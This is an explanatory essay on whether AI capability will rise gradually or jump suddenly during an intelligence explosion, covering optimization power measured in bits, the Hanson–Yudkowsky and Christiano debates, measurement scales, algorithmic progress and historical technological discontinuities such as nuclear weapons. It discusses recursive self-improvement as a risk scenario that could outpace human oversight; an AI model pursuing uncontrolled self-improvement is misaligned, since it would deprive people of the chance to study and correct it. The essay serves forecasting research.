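# Sudden jumps or gradual improvement in AI capability, and what this means for fast takeoff

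## What does it mean for an AI to improve suddenly or gradually?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones, until AI far exceeds human ability. Some researchers expect this to happen in a sudden jump, perhaps over days, from a world that still looks fairly normal. Others expect continuous improvement, though possibly very fast. The difference matters because continuous improvement would let people study and regulate weaker systems before they face dangerous ones, whereas after a jump they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

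A common reason for doubting a sudden jump in AI capability is that optimizers seem to differ only by degree. They range from bad to superb, with no obvious line between decent and superb, so AI should improve gradually. The main objection is that the step at which AI becomes able to drive its own improvement could be unlike the others. People on both sides use several of these terms loosely, so the definitions come first.

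### Optimizers, capability and takeoff

An optimizer is a system that searches among possibilities for ones that rank high by some goal. A car's route planner, for example, compares many ways across town and picks a quick one. A system's optimization power is how far up the ranking it can reach. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring this by how small a share of all possible outcomes would be at least as good as the one the system achieved.

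Capability is what a system can do, as shown by tasks, contests or economic results. A learner driver's capability is the set of journeys and parking manoeuvres the learner can complete, whatever their eyesight and reaction times. Capability can change much more than optimization power does. Suppose a new version of the route planner finds a way to the harbour that is one minute quicker. The planner has barely improved, but the minute it saves could let the driver catch the last ferry instead of missing it. The ferry's departure time is a threshold, a level at which a small change in a cause produces a large change in its effect.

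Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In chess, the matching period ran from the first programs that could beat a decent club player to the programs that no grandmaster could beat. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter for newcomers, distinguishes takeoff speed, which is how quickly things change once advanced AI arrives, from timelines, which are about when it arrives.

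Recursive self-improvement is when AI does some or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. A blacksmith who forges a better hammer and uses it to make better tongs and a better anvil is in the same kind of loop. Most such loops are harmless and rather slow. "FOOM", a word meant to sound like something going up in flames, is the nickname for a loop that speeds itself up until it is very fast.

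### How big is a jump?

Almost any record of progress moves in small steps when viewed closely, since new products come out on particular days, so the mathematical sense of "discontinuous" is of little use here. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a more practical definition, in which a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new program added 300 overnight, that would be a six-year discontinuity. In a real example the group gives, computer chess ratings jumped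 in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress at earlier rates.

In its definition, AI Impacts treats a measure's first rise from zero separately, because any such rise amounts to infinitely many years of progress on that measure. For example, the number of scooters of some brand goes from zero to one when the first leaves the factory.

Two things in the definition need judgment, and much of the later disagreement comes from them. The first is which measure to use. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the dispute, gives a thought experiment in which an AI's "effective IQ" triples every year, but people can observe it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes entirely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The IQ tripled in the later year just as it had in every other, but almost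 any measure that ordinary people care about jumped enormously.

The other is the trend used for comparison. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising. The Industrial Revolution can be called a continuation of that curve, but it is a break from the flat-looking line of the preceding centuries. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the long-run curve and reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a jump either in capability or in how fast capability is rising. The second kind of jump matters for self-improvement, because an AI that began to improve itself might be no more capable at first but be improving ten times as fast as before.

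By contrast, a feedback loop that speeds up gradually would not strictly be a discontinuity. As AI Impacts points out, each round would be only a little faster than the one before, though the result could seem much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

### Smooth is one thing, slow is another

How fast AI improves is a separate question from whether it improves in jumps. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast improvement without jumps to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though any point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. The forecast it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, has no jumps, yet AI goes from 20% of human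 jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year.

Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of takeoff. Here "fast" means anything from days to a few years, which is broader than Bostrom's usage.

| | Slow | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Continuous** | Each year's AI is a little better than the last. Over forty years it moves from drafting letters to running companies and laboratories. | AI does a tenth of the work of AI research, then a third, then all of it. No version surprises those who follow the trend, but only three years separate a useful assistant from a system better than any scientist. |
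| **Discontinuous** | A laboratory finds one missing idea, and its next system makes twenty years' worth of progress at once and matches human experts. Further gains need new chip factories and long experiments, so AI takes another thirty years to pull far ahead. | A system slightly better than its predecessor turns out to be just good enough to redesign itself. It is below human level on Monday and beyond any group of humans by Friday. |

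*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for a slow takeoff because governments and researchers need time to respond. It also argues for a continuous takeoff because safety methods that worked on the last generation of AI would then be more likely to work on the next.

Many writers conflate speed with continuity by calling a discontinuous takeoff "fast" and a smooth one "slow". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage. A smooth takeoff may well finish earlier than a sharp one, because moderately good AI starts helping with AI research early and brings the next systems forward, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to that research until near the end.

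The best-known attempt to make "slow takeoff" testable comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval (and likewise over eight years before two). World output now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, already far above today's rate, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The name "slow" can therefore mislead, because a world could pass the test and still go from something like today's economy to annual doublings in well under a decade.

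By this standard, nearly all of economic history has been slow. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked estimates of world output going back into prehistory and found two apparent exceptions, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4,000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the time agriculture began, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though records from so far back are sparse.

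However, the test tracks economic output, which can lag behind capability. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* relates Yudkowsky's objection that regulators may keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, while a dangerous system can act without anyone's permission. In that case, capability could rise smoothly and the economy would still skip the four-year doubling.

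### Where the dispute came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

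Good's reasoning begins with a machine already far above human level. That makes the first round of improvement easy to believe in, but it doesn't explain how the machine came to exist, what its slightly weaker predecessors could do, or how long each round would take. When Yudkowsky returned to the passage in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he framed the question in terms of growth rates, asking how much ability a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking.

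By then Yudkowsky had already debated this publicly with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. In his account, loops of mutually improving tools are common but usually run out quickly, and no more than three in all of history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

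Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a team devoted to doing so. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing any rivals. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to count, because the tools did not do enough to improve the minds making them. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would have a much stronger loop. Yudkowsky argued that progress from such a loop should either peter out or accelerate explosively, which he called going "FOOM". Anything in between would require an improbably exact balance.

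Christiano restated the gradual view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, arguing that a slightly worse version of a useful technology usually comes first. He conceded much more to Yudkowsky than Hanson did. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which maps the main positions, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a separate jump in ability around human level. The paper describes Hanson as expecting neither, but still expecting rapid growth, with the economy doubling every few weeks or months. Christiano holds the gradual view with limited confidence, giving about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning one that fails the doubling test.

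### The argument and the objection

The argument from degrees has three steps.

1. Optimization power varies by degree. Between a good optimizer and a very good one there is room for others of every strength.
2. So capability has no threshold. A slightly stronger optimizer can do slightly more, all the way up.
3. So there will be no discontinuous intelligence explosion. AI will pass through the intermediate levels on its way to the high ones.

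Each inference in this argument needs its own support. Step 2 needs a reason to think that capability changes smoothly with optimization power, since gradual changes can have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes at a particular temperature. Step 3 assumes that developers will build the intermediate systems, but they might skip from a weak design to a strong one. It also assumes that self-improvement behaves like other capabilities.

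The objection is to that last assumption. Even if optimizers differ by degree, and nearly everything they do improves by degree, building better AI could be an exception. Below a certain level, an AI that tries to build a better AI might find a few improvements and then no more, while just above that level each improvement would make the next one possible, much as a nuclear chain reaction either dies out or grows. This supposed level is called the FOOM point. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, an entry in a personal wiki, describes a scenario in which takeoff is soft until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then hard once it crosses the threshold. Decades of smooth progress beforehand would not be evidence against this scenario, so the objection is hard to test.

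*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that very fast improvement above human level is not enough for a jump. The ability to self-improve would have to appear suddenly, instead of growing from weak to strong like other abilities. Christiano argues that it won't, because AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it.

Step 1 depends on whether an optimizer's strength is a matter of degree, and on what scale. Most of the evidence bears on step 2. It concerns whether technologies usually improve without large jumps, whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans reveals a threshold in intelligence, whether AI models gain abilities suddenly as they grow, and whether progress at the frontier of AI has been smooth. Step 3 and the objection to it depend on whether a jump occurs when AI starts to improve AI. Whether the feedback in AI research is strong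 enough to run away is a separate question, because a feedback loop can run away without a jump. Even if all three steps hold, they rule out at most the bottom row of the table, and the three-year climb in the top row would still need a separate answer.

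## Is the strength of an optimizer a matter of degree?

On the best-known scale, the strength of an optimizer is a matter of degree. One optimizer can be slightly stronger than another, and the scale has no natural break between very weak and very strong. This supports the first step of the argument from degrees, but it supports the other two steps less than it may seem to, because a continuous scale, such as a thermometer's, can measure sudden changes as well as gradual ones.

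### Optimization power in bits

The scale comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. To use it:

1. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the optimizer's goal.
2. Find what share of them are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved.
3. Turn that share upside down (1/1,000 becomes 1,000) and take the base-two logarithm, which is the number of times 1 must double to reach that number.

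Yes, an optimizer's strength can be measured in bits, based on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieves. Each extra bit halves that share. Suppose a host wants to seat ten guests in ten chairs so that neighbours get on. There are about 3.6 million possible seating plans. If 36 of them are at least as good as the one the host picks, that is one plan in 100,000, or 16.6 bits. A one-in-a-million plan would be 19.9 bits, and a one-in-two-million plan 20.9 bits. Matching a 20-bit plan by seating people at random is about as likely as tossing twenty heads in a row.

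Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because real optimizers reach outcomes that make up an extremely small fraction of the possible ones. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

A host who spends another minute on the seating plan might raise it from 16.6 to 17 bits of optimization, and seating guests remains the same activity at any number of bits.

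### What more selection buys

The simplest optimizer tries several things and keeps the best. If quality follows a given normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected quality of the best of *n* tries depends only on *n*. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute it. For example, a basketball scout might measure *n* random adults and sign the tallest, where the average height is 175 cm and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 7 cm.

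| People measured | Bits, roughly | Standard deviations above average | Height of the tallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 186 cm |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 198 cm |
| 1 million | 20 | 4.9 | 209 cm |
| 10 billion | 33 | 6.4 | 220 cm |

(The last row would require more people than exist.) *The power of selection* (2022) explains that the best of *n* tries is roughly a one-in-*n* find, so measuring twice as many people adds about one bit. That bit adds 2.3 cm when the scout goes from ten people to twenty, but only about 1 cm from one million to two million. The expected best cannot exceed √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations, which grows very slowly.

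This favours the gradual view in two ways. The scout can stop at any number of people, so scouts of every strength are possible. Extra searching also helps less and less, so a scout who looks at twice as many people as a rival ends up with a player who is barely taller.

However, the diminishing returns come from the bell curve, not from optimization itself. Suppose the scout is looking for the largest town in a list. Town sizes have a much longer tail than heights, and in many countries the number of towns above a given size roughly halves when that size doubles. Each doubling of the list therefore roughly doubles the size of the largest town the scout can expect to find. The scout still gains one bit per doubling, but each bit now adds more to the size of the town than the last one did, rather than less. There is still no jump, because the scout can stop anywhere in the list.

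### What the bits leave out

The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't show how much better one is than another. Going from the second-best outcome to the best always adds exactly one bit, whether that means a slightly saltier soup or a drug that cures a disease instead of one that fails.

Even if optimizers differ by degree, it doesn't follow that capability has no threshold. Yudkowsky noted that talking about the degree to which a plan is optimized requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews several proposed measures. Some start from a utility function, and others from an ordering, which ranks outcomes without showing how much better one is than another. A utility function adds that information, but whether progress looks smooth then depends on the numbers it assigns. For example, if the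 goal is to cure a disease and only one compound does so, utility jumps at that compound.

The number of bits also depends on what counts as a possible outcome. A route planner that picks the best of 1,000 sensible routes across town scores about 10 bits. If we add 999,000 routes that circle the same roundabout several times, the planner scores about 20 bits for picking the same route. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the measure needs some prior way of counting or weighing the possibilities, but one commenter complained that the result seemed to reflect the size of the problem more than anything else.

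Another difficulty is that an optimizer has a different score for every task. The wiki entry *Optimization* points out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had great optimization power in chess but almost none in any other field. We can easily picture chess programs of every strength between a beginner and Deep Blue, but it's harder to say what lies halfway between Deep Blue and a person, who plays worse chess but can also cook and argue about politics. Any overall score needs weights for the different tasks, so a system's score would jump if it suddenly learned a heavily weighted one. Yudkowsky reserved "intelligence" for efficient optimization across many domains, and did not equate it with a number of bits in any one of them.

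Measuring optimization in bits also leaves out effort. Two chess programs that always choose the same moves have the same number of bits, even if one takes a second per move and the other takes a year, though they would do very differently in a tournament. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a critique from 2014, objected that discussions of the idea ignored computational complexity, the theory of how much work it takes to solve a problem. It concluded that Yudkowsky's definition could not be used to track the pace of AI development. One reply defended optimization power as a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), the researcher Alex Altair suggested reserving the word "power" for bits per unit of time, just as physicists use it for energy per unit of time. That would distinguish the two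 chess programs, but it would not help with the examples of the soups and the drugs.

### The same progress on different scales

If bits are only one of several possible scales, it matters whether progress that looks smooth on one scale also looks smooth on the others. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates this with chess ratings. The usual Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, playing strength, which is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

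Take the imaginary chess programs that gain 50 points a year, and let them play an opponent who starts level with them and never improves. Ignoring draws, the results are:

| Year | Lead in rating points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating climbs in a straight line and the odds grow exponentially, while the share of games won shoots up at first and then hardly moves. All three columns describe the same games. Ord notes that some papers report that chess AI improves only linearly, unlike AI in other fields, when they could equally have reported exponential improvement. He doubts that there is always a fact of the matter about which scale is the natural one. (Marking schemes in AI tests can cause similar trouble, for example by giving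 no credit for an answer that is nearly right.)

The size of a discontinuity can also depend on the scale. If a rating has been rising by 50 points a year, an overnight leap of 300 points equals six years of progress. The same leap multiplies the odds of winning by 5.6. Over the previous year, the odds rose by a quarter of their level just before the leap. Projecting that rise as a straight line makes the leap equal to more than 18 years of progress, while projecting the odds as an exponential gives six years again. A smooth conversion between scales can stretch or shrink a jump, but it can't create or remove one. A conversion with a threshold can create one, as when a driver who saves a minute catches the last ferry.

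Ord works out which conclusions about explosive growth survive a change of scale. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, so does the other. Chess ratings and odds of winning are similar in this sense, but the share of games won is not similar to either, since it can never pass 100%. Similar measures always agree on whether progress is singular, meaning that it heads for infinity by some finite date. (Ord thinks real progress is unlikely to do this, mainly because each trip round the feedback loop probably takes some minimum time.)

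Whether AI progress is faster than exponential can depend on how we measure it. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the measure will grow faster than any exponential, but its logarithm will grow only about as fast as the square of the time. So a report that AI's growth rate is increasing means little unless we know what was measured and why we should prefer that measure to its logarithm.

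When measures are not similar, an infinite value on one of them need not mean anything dramatic. A machine's average time between failures goes to infinity if its share of correct answers reaches 100%, which is unremarkable for a simple job. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations gave an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. He gives the same warning about time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the AI might still lack creativity or be slow to learn new things.

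### Optimizers that use a better method

The scout got better results only by measuring more people. But optimizers also differ in kind, because some use better methods, and a better method can improve results more than any realistic amount of extra effort.

Suppose a coach is picking a four-person relay team from 400 runners whose times independently follow the same bell curve. The coach could sort them into 100 teams at random and keep the fastest team. That team would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than an average team, which is roughly a one-in-160 result, or 7 bits. Alternatively, the coach could split the same 400 runners into four groups of 100, one for each leg, and keep the fastest runner from each group. That team would be about 5 standard deviations better than average, which is nearly a one-in-four-million result, or 22 bits.

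This follows from the rule in *The power of selection* that selecting *k* equal and independent parts separately goes √*k* times as far as selecting whole combinations. The essay applies it to genetics, where picking the best version of each of 23 chromosomes would go about 4.8 times as far as picking the best complete set.

The coach could also use an intermediate method and try out pairs of runners, which would give a result about 3.5 standard deviations better than average, or 12 bits of optimization. But a coach who has thought of timing runners separately has no reason to stop at pairs. The last step of the argument from degrees fails to account for cases like this, where intermediate optimizers are possible but nobody builds them.

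Computer scientists classify methods more strictly, by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Finding a name in an unsorted list may require reading every entry. If the list is alphabetical, one can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. For 16 names the saving is small, since the first method takes at most 16 steps and the second takes about 4. For a million names, the first can take a million steps, while the second still needs only about 20. The two methods belong to different complexity classes, and the gap between them widens without limit as the list grows.

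Chess provides a famous example of a better method. A program that chooses a move by looking ahead faces about 36 legal moves in each position, so looking four half-moves ahead (two by each side) means evaluating 36 × 36 × 36 × 36 positions, or about 1.7 million. Alpha-beta pruning, which several people invented independently in the 1950s and 1960s, skips positions that can't affect the choice. For example, if the program has already found a safe move, it can reject a different move as soon as it finds a reply that lets the opponent take its queen for nothing, without checking the opponent's 35 other replies.

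At best, pruning cuts the 1.7 million positions to about 2,600 without making the chosen move any worse. If there are *b* moves in each position and the program looks *d* half-moves ahead, ideal pruning reduces the number of positions from *b*<sup>*d*</sup> to roughly *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup>. The program can therefore look up to twice as far ahead for about the same effort. For a search of eight half-moves, ideal pruning reduces the count from 2.8 trillion positions to 3.4 million. Getting the same depth from faster hardware alone would take a computer more than 800,000 times as fast.

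Alpha-beta is less of a problem for the gradual view than it first appears. At best, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 36, so the work still grows exponentially. Getting the full saving also requires the program to examine the best moves first, which it can't do reliably without already knowing which moves are best. If it examines them in the worst order, it saves nothing. Programmers have found many ways to guess a good order, such as trying captures first or starting with the moves that looked best in a shallower search, and each brings the program somewhat closer to the full saving. So even when two methods differ in kind, users can get the benefits of the better one gradually.

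Chess alone can't show how common large steps are. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known ways to solve one problem exactly. They found that algorithms improved in large but infrequent steps, while hardware improved smoothly. About half of the families barely improved. Another 14% changed completely, usually because someone replaced a method whose work grew exponentially with the size of the problem with one whose work grew much more slowly. In 1971, for example, Donald Knuth found such a method for building the best possible search tree (a structure for looking things up quickly), and two other researchers found an even faster one the same year.

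How much a better algorithm speeds up a task depends on the size of the problem. For finding the nearest neighbour of a point, Sherry and Thompson calculated that better algorithms gave a 15-fold speed-up with a hundred data points and a speed-up of about four million with a hundred million points. A discovery like that does little for people with small problems, and people with large ones may have given up on them long before. In AI, a new algorithm causes a sudden jump only if it is much faster on problems of the size that developers already face.

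In contrast, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that improvements tended to be incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve over the years. In the six areas it examined, algorithms contributed between half as much as hardware and about the same amount. The two studies probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Sherry and Thompson recorded an improvement only when it lowered the theoretical growth rate of an algorithm's worst-case work, so their data left out the many small refinements between those discoveries. Their method was bound to show progress as a series of jumps, but the jumps didn't have to be so large.

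A large improvement in one algorithm may improve a whole AI system only slightly. If an algorithm takes up half of a system's running time and someone makes it a million times faster, the whole system becomes only about twice as fast. For one discovery to cause a discontinuity in AI, it would have to remove the main bottleneck, and the rest of the system would have to be already good enough to take advantage of it. That could happen, most plausibly if developers had long been using a poor method for some step in self-improvement and had plenty of spare computing power when a better one appeared.

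Altair's essay sketches how optimization power, measured in bits, could grow. One curve rises steadily, while another stays low for a long time and then shoots up. Both are drawn on the same continuous axis, so even though optimization power comes in degrees, AI may not gain it in small steps.

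## Do technologies usually improve without large jumps?

Technologies usually improve without large jumps. But jumps are common enough that history alone can't rule one out for AI, and some of the largest came when a technology first became able to do a job at all.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

Christiano's case for gradual progress has two premises:

1. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
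2. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the world.

The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse AI, which would have a slightly worse predecessor of its own, and so on back to today's systems. If both premises hold at every step, no system has a much larger effect than the one before it. A jump can happen only if, at some step, nobody builds the slightly worse system, or somebody builds it and it turns out to be nearly useless.

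Competition is the main reason to expect few large jumps. Suppose bakers would pay a lot for an oven that uses half as much fuel. Many firms will try to make one, and because an oven that saves 5% also sells, they will release each small improvement as they find it. By the time one firm reaches 50%, its rivals are probably selling ovens that save 45%. Large jumps are easier on measures that firms don't compete on. No firm is trying to make the loudest oven door, for example, so anyone who tried could probably double the record quickly.

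Christiano gave two beliefs behind this reasoning in a 2021 discussion with Ngo and others. He thinks that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that bigger returns generally attract more people. He regards the first as the stronger regularity. Either one makes it unlikely that a small team will find a small idea with an enormous effect in a field where many people are already looking.

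Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a version of the argument based on cost in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015). If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, then a project that is a great bargain this year was already a good deal last year, and somebody would have done it then. New technologies could still be suddenly very good, but only if they were also very expensive. The argument assumes that people knew last year that the project was possible.

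### What happened in 38 trends

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved in sudden jumps, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. It then looked for data on related measures, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and set many suggestions aside because it couldn't find such data.

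For each new record, they estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually treating it as a straight line or an exponential. They then measured the jump in years of progress at that rate, minus the years that had actually passed. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine raised it to 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

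The group counted every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. A researcher also labelled a discontinuity "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. A new point far above the best-fitting line isn't very surprising if the earlier records are few and scattered.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years' worth of progress. Of the 88 such discontinuities, 39 were large but only 20 were robust. Ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than a century's worth of progress.

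| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | About 230 |
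| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

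Some famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, caused at most a modest jump in output per worker. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, but the researchers found no clear jump.

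Four of the ten events are about crossing the Atlantic quickly. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why the 1919 flight was such a large jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909, so with enough range to cross the ocean it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. They got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could yet fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner.

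Missiles brought a jump in speed for a similar reason. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it can't cross an ocean unless it starts out extremely fast. Any missile that crossed the Atlantic in 1957 therefore had to be far faster than the aeroplanes. Grace points out that someone following the steady gains in rocket speed could have predicted this jump.

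The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size for a different reason. Hardly anyone else wanted such a large ship. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, its owners never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Even the size of this jump depends on the trend used for comparison. British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, and if we expect all ships to follow that curve, the jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

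The full set of 88 discontinuities fits the competition argument fairly well. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and 0.7 for all other measures. Buyers usually want a good ship more than a big one, so builders have less reason to increase size whenever they can. However, these averages include many unclear cases, and 17 of the discontinuities come from two measures of Royal Navy ship size.

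Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Growth rates changed sharply in fifteen of the 38 trends, and in fourteen of those at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the jump and 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

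### Why nuclear weapons jumped

Nuclear weapons are the most important exception to the gradual pattern, as Christiano accepts. Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, that number doubled twice, from around 0.5 to 2. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500, another eleven doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 years with a different fit to the earlier trend.

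*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) begins its explanation with physics. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from the nuclei, which hold far more. A kilogram of uranium can yield about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Even the weakest nuclear source that Grace lists holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical fuel, and no source falls between them.

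A powerful new principle doesn't have to cause a jump, since the first machines to use it may use it badly. The first jet-powered cars to beat ordinary cars were only slightly faster, and then kept improving. The first nuclear weapons were also inefficient, releasing only about a four-thousandth of the energy that the same weight of uranium could yield. But Grace argues that nobody could have made one so inefficient that it only matched TNT, because a nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material.

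A commenter objected that small nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with the force of only about ten tons of TNT. A reply pointed out that the relevant measure is power per kilogram, on which the Davy Crockett was much closer to other nuclear weapons than to TNT. It's also unclear whether a weak bomb would have been easier to make in 1945, when uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce.

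Timing also contributed to the jump. Physicists mostly came to believe that nuclear weapons were possible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States was spending about 1% of a year's national output on building them. No one had been developing slightly worse or more expensive bombs in the preceding decades, so competition had no time to produce the usual gradual improvements.

Early nuclear weapons look very different when compared with ordinary explosives by cost instead of weight. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Including factories and development, the average was about $111,000. A ton of actual TNT cost about $10,500 at its 1920 price. So the first nuclear weapons were probably no cheaper than ordinary explosives of the same power, and may have been much more expensive. The evidence is thin,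 and the TNT figure excludes the cost of turning the TNT into bombs.

This is some support for Christiano, whose argument is more about value for money than about power per kilogram. But Grace's explanation for the similar costs doesn't involve competition. The United States was in a hurry, and may have kept paying for speed until the bombs lost their cost advantage. Explosive power per dollar was also not the war planners' ultimate concern. One aeroplane could now do the work of a large fleet of bombers, and Grace notes that the aeroplanes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. On a measure that included those costs, nuclear weapons might look like a jump.

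### How common are jumps?

In the AI Impacts investigation, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The share for technologies in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked cases that somebody thought looked discontinuous. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The bound is not strict, because some of the datasets cover short periods, and poor records may have caused real jumps to fail the robustness test.

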